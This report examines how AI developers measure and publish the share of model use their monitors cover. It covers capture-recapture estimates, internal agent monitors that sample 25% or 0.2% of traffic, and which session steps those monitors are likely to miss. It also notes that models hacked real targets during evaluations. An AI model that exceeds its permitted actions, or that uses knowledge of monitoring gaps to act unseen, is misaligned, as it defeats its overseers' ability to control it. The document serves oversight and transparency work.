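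Seeded accounts can also be used to measure the detection rate. If the monitoring flags 60 out of 100 seeded accounts, it catches about 60% of similar attacks, give or take ten percentage points. But real attackers may behave differently. A tester who knows how the classifiers work might write attacks that are too hard to detect, while copying last year's cases might make them too easy. Staff who know a test is under way may also look more carefully. And because the host decides how many accounts to seed, the test can't measure how many real attackers there are.

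A host can estimate how many malicious accounts it has missed by comparing two detection methods that work independently. Suppose one team finds 60 malicious accounts by analysing stored text, another finds 50 by tracing payments and IP addresses, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50, which suggests that it finds about 60% of malicious accounts. Its 60 accounts would then be 60% of a total of about 100. The two teams found 80 different accounts between them, so both missed about 20.

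This works only if being found by one method doesn't affect an account's chance of being found by the other. In practice, careless attackers are easier to find by any method. Suppose there are 200 malicious accounts, half careless and half careful, and each method finds 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. Each method finds 90 accounts, about 65 of them on both lists, and the calculation gives a total of about 125. The two methods together find about 115, so the host would conclude it had found nearly all of them while 85 were still active.

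Banning accounts too quickly causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If the host closes an account as soon as the first team flags it, the second team may never find it, so the overlap shrinks. The two teams would have to work on records from the same period without seeing each other's results.

Neither team can find an attacker who uses only a private open-weight copy, so the total excludes those cases too. Outside tips can reveal them, because a break-in victim, the police or another AI company may find evidence of misuse on a surface that the host doesn't monitor. Anthropic learned from a tip that contractors were misusing an API key, which its own monitoring had missed.

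Tips from outsiders can serve as the second method in the overlap calculation. Suppose a host's monitoring finds 60 cases of misuse of its models in three months, and outsiders report 40, of which the host had already found 10. Its monitoring found a quarter of the reported cases. If it found the same share of all cases, there were about 240 in total. Because the overlap is only 10 cases, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 420. The host could also check where the 40 reported cases took place. If only 16 happened on surfaces where it keeps text, its coverage of reported misuse is 40%, even if its coverage of use is 71%.

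These figures apply to all misuse only if the tips are a fair sample of it, which they probably aren't. A ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital is more likely to produce a report than a quiet theft of email, and a person who asks about a weapon but never builds one may leave no victim to report it. Investigators may also know that someone used AI but not know which model or surface. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, notes that people who share such images rarely disclose how they made them. A host would have to leave those cases out of its calculation, and they may be the most likely to come from private copies.

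## What developers disclose about their coverage

Developers publish a lot about their safety work, but most of their figures show what monitoring detected, not how much use was monitored. The most detailed figures concern the developers' own use of AI, not their customers'.

### Enforcement counts

On its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

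Anthropic doesn't break down its total of banned accounts by surface or reason. It can ban an account for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on supported regions. Someone who signs up from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude could count the same as someone who asks for ransomware. One operator can also account for thousands of bans, as with the proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If the total doubled in the next half-year, the cause could be more misuse, better classifiers, wider coverage or more sign-ups.

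Anthropic's child-safety figures are more specific. It sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. About 84% of them (12,614) came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet catalogued. Anthropic lists 193 more for grooming, trafficking and similar dangers, which leaves 254 reports outside the published categories.

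Anthropic says it does this detection "on our first-party services". The count is therefore weak evidence about Claude on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS screens images itself and would presumably make any reports under its own name. It is less clear whether the count covers Claude on Microsoft Foundry, because Anthropic operates the model but Microsoft sells it.

Even for the first-party services, a reader can't infer coverage from the number of reports. Anthropic could have made 15,079 reports by scanning every upload, or by scanning half of them if twice as many contained abuse.

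Anthropic also reports on content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, but these reports cover only certain features of Claude.ai. In an overview of one report, Anthropic notes that other protections, including classifiers that check prompts, apply to features outside the law's scope as well. A feature missing from these reports may therefore still be monitored.

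### Threat reports

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers seven kinds of harm, from cyber operations and scams to biological misuse. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel it has found rather than typical misuse, which makes sense for a report meant to help other companies recognise new threats. But the report doesn't give the total number of accounts Anthropic investigated, so readers can't tell whether the published cases are most of what it found or a tiny fraction.

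The individual cases are detailed. For the Russian espionage operation, Anthropic names the malware and describes more than 20 target organisations. But it doesn't say whether the operation used an app, the API or a cloud platform, so readers can't tell where the monitoring worked.

The missing total matters most for Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. To judge how reassuring this is, readers need to know what share of those models' traffic the investigators could search, including traffic on Amazon's and Google's clouds. It would also help to know how many cases in the report began with an outside tip, since monitoring might have missed those cases.

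In the "Post-Deployment Monitoring" section of its summary of voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) says it updates its classifiers and other detection methods to reflect how people use its models. The rest of the section mostly describes ways for outsiders to report problems, such as a form for security flaws, bug bounties and an email address for jailbreaks. These can expose failures that monitoring missed, but only if an outsider notices them first.

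### The figure of one half

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closer to a coverage figure, though for the company's internal use of its models. According to ai.rud.is, roughly half of the tokens from internal agent software at some point reached one monitor that reads both prompts and replies. thezvi quotes a condensed version of the same part of the report, which gives the sampling rates but not this total, so the figure is unconfirmed.

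Half is surprisingly high for a monitor that samples 25% of potentially consequential tool use from common coding agents and much less of most other traffic. One possible explanation is that agents resend their history at each step, which gives the monitor several chances to read the same token. The table below illustrates this, assuming the monitor samples each step independently with a 25% chance and reads the whole prompt.

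| Steps in which a token appears | Chance that the monitor reads it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 10 | 94% |

The monitor also reads everything that a separate monitor of replies has flagged, which would raise the total. If this explanation is right, the figure of one half overstates how well the monitor covers the end of a session. An agent's last action appears in only one step, so the monitor would have a 25% chance of seeing it, even if the action deleted something important.

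The one-half figure applies only to agent software, and Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, although it logs most of that use. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating happened on the surface where it sampled 0.2% of traffic. The average alone does not show that coverage there was so low.

The figure is also out of date, because Anthropic had widened this monitoring by the end of August.

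Even an up-to-date coverage figure wouldn't show how well the monitoring works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge this from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but a later filter can discard a flag before anyone sees it. If monitors flagged 90 of 100 attacks and the filter discarded 60 of those flags, reviewers would see only 30. The August report may partly answer this criticism because it includes the results for the later filter that thezvi discussed.

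OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. But GovAI knew of only two developers, including OpenAI, that had published anything about this kind of monitoring, so its criticism applies to the developers that have disclosed the most.

After its models hacked real targets during evaluations, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Greg Casar complained that the company hadn't fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. These runs were tests, not customer use, but readers would need the same kinds of information to interpret a coverage figure.

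### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies from 0 to 100 on their transparency about topics ranging from training data to economic impact. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers divided the companies into three groups, shown in the table below.

| Group | Companies | Average | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
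| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 | IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 | Since 2024, Amazon fell 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 | Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each; Mistral fell 37 points |

Some of the decline may come from changes in method. The researchers added indicators in 2025, including some on usage data and monitoring. They also gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't.

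Usage data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with training data, computing power and economic impact. A company can score highly overall without revealing its coverage, because most points are for other things, such as where it got its training data or how much energy it used.

Anthropic disclosed enough to earn the point on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI did. One of the two was the policy on retaining and deleting data. Anthropic has since published detailed retention rules for its Covered Models, so it might do better now.

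All five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the researchers scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were in the middle group. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one. For many of the topics that companies disclose least about, the researchers don't expect market forces to improve disclosure.

### What the law requires

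Rules in the EU, California and New York deal with what large developers must do after releasing a model, but none appears to require them to report what share of use they monitor on each surface, such as apps or APIs.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to monitor those models after release. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, reporting channels and bug bounties, similar to those in Anthropic's summary. Signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a shortened version. In the Transparency Index, signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

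California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Anthropic published its framework for complying with the law in December 2025. The law defines critical incidents mainly by serious harm or loss of control, so a classifier outage with no known victims probably wouldn't count, even if it lasted for months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but generally gives developers less time to report incidents.

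A developer could probably meet all these requirements by describing its monitoring in general terms. Bengio and colleagues found that at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. These frameworks describe the tests and safeguards a company intends to use, so even a very good one wouldn't show whether the company's classifiers ran on every surface last month.

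### A model disclosure

The table below is an invented example of what a developer could publish twice a year. Both monitoring columns give percentages of each surface's tokens.

| Surface | Share of all tokens | Screened live | Stored and analysed by software | Who holds the text | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | 35% | 100% | 100% | Developer | None |
| Standard API | 22% | 100% | 100% | Developer | Vetted biology labs: scored but not blocked |
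| API with ZDR | 14% | 100% | 0% | No one | Flagged child abuse images |
| Third-party clouds | 18% | 90% | 30% | Cloud companies, or no one | One small cloud service has no live screening |
| Developer's own staff | 10% | 20% | 50% | Developer | Some non-coding use |
| Contractors and outside testers | 1% | 60% | 60% | Developer or tester | Some tests run with classifiers off |

This developer screens about 90% of all tokens live and analyses 68% after storing them. Below the table, it would give the period covered, the publication date and a list of known gaps. The list might include 16 days in March when the biology classifiers didn't run on a contractor platform, which affected 0.1% of tokens. If the developer also publishes open-weight models, it should add that the table excludes private copies of them.

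The percentages should come from logs rather than policy. The Next Web reported that the contractor platforms went eleven months without any biology screening. Anthropic's policy might have suggested that 100% of use there was screened. A fuller table could have separate columns for biology and cybersecurity, since one classifier can fail while the other keeps working.

A reader could already fill in much of the column on who holds the text using the policy pages of Anthropic, AWS, Google and Microsoft, but those pages don't include the token shares or measured percentages.

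### Attackers and trade secrets

Attackers can already learn from policy pages where hosts store little or no text. Such a table would give them new information only about surfaces where companies promise monitoring but the logs show little of it. Developers could still reasonably worry that the table would steer attackers towards the surface with the least monitoring.

Disclosing more technical details could do greater damage, because someone who knows exactly which requests a monitor skips, or how far apart to space their questions, can plan around it. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring out of the public August report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and other models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't mention the ones it had withheld, which suggests that withholding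 them was useful. Anthropic published the 0.2% sampling rate in the same report, so it evidently considered the percentages safer to release than the methods.

The trade-secret objection applies mainly to the token shares. A competitor could use them to see how much a developer depends on Amazon or Google, and the cloud companies could use them in negotiations. Outside firms already publish rough estimates of spending on each model, but these don't show how a developer's traffic is split between its own API and the clouds.

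Publishing ranges would help with both worries. A developer could put its total coverage at 50–75% without revealing the exact mix of its business, but readers wouldn't notice a later fall from 74% to 51%. Wide ranges can also hide important differences on small surfaces. "Under 25%" could mean that a classifier checks a fifth of the contractors' traffic or that nobody has switched it on, so zero needs its own entry.

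A delay would give the developer time to fix a gap before attackers read about it. The Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July, so it already has a short delay. But customers and regulators can't respond to a gap during the delay, and a long delay can make the whole table obsolete. For example, Anthropic's universal 30-day retention rule lasted from 9 June to 1 September 2026. A report on January to June published at the end of September would have described a rule that Anthropic had already replaced.

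It would make more sense to delay only the entries that could help an attacker. The developer could publish the rest on time and note that it has withheld, say, two gaps affecting less than 1% of tokens. SB 53 already takes a similar approach to the documents it covers. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

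Anthropic reveals more about some of its redactions than others. In its August report, it listed ten controls that protect its model weights and redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. The contents page of its February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", without giving its topic.

A confidential audit could cover the exact figures. The auditor would see the logs, the token shares and the unfixed gaps, and publish a statement on whether the public table is accurate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews one part of the February Risk Report, is a partial precedent. Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document that included an internal review of the report and some results of internal monitoring. METR told readers what kinds of private evidence it had received.

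An audit requires the public to trust the auditor, and the auditor to trust that the developer has shown it everything. The developer may also choose the auditor. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has sections on selecting external reviewers and on their access, so the company could add coverage figures to that process. But outside review isn't automatic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so when the report came out, according to thezvi.

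The best compromise is probably for developers to publish a table with figures in ranges, on time except for unfixed gaps, and for an auditor to check the exact version. The auditor would be most useful for finding surfaces that the developer has left out, because an auditor who checked only the listed rows could confirm every percentage and still miss a platform with 50,000 users. To find such omissions, the auditor could compare the total number of tokens the company's computers processed with the total in the table, and ask where any difference came from.
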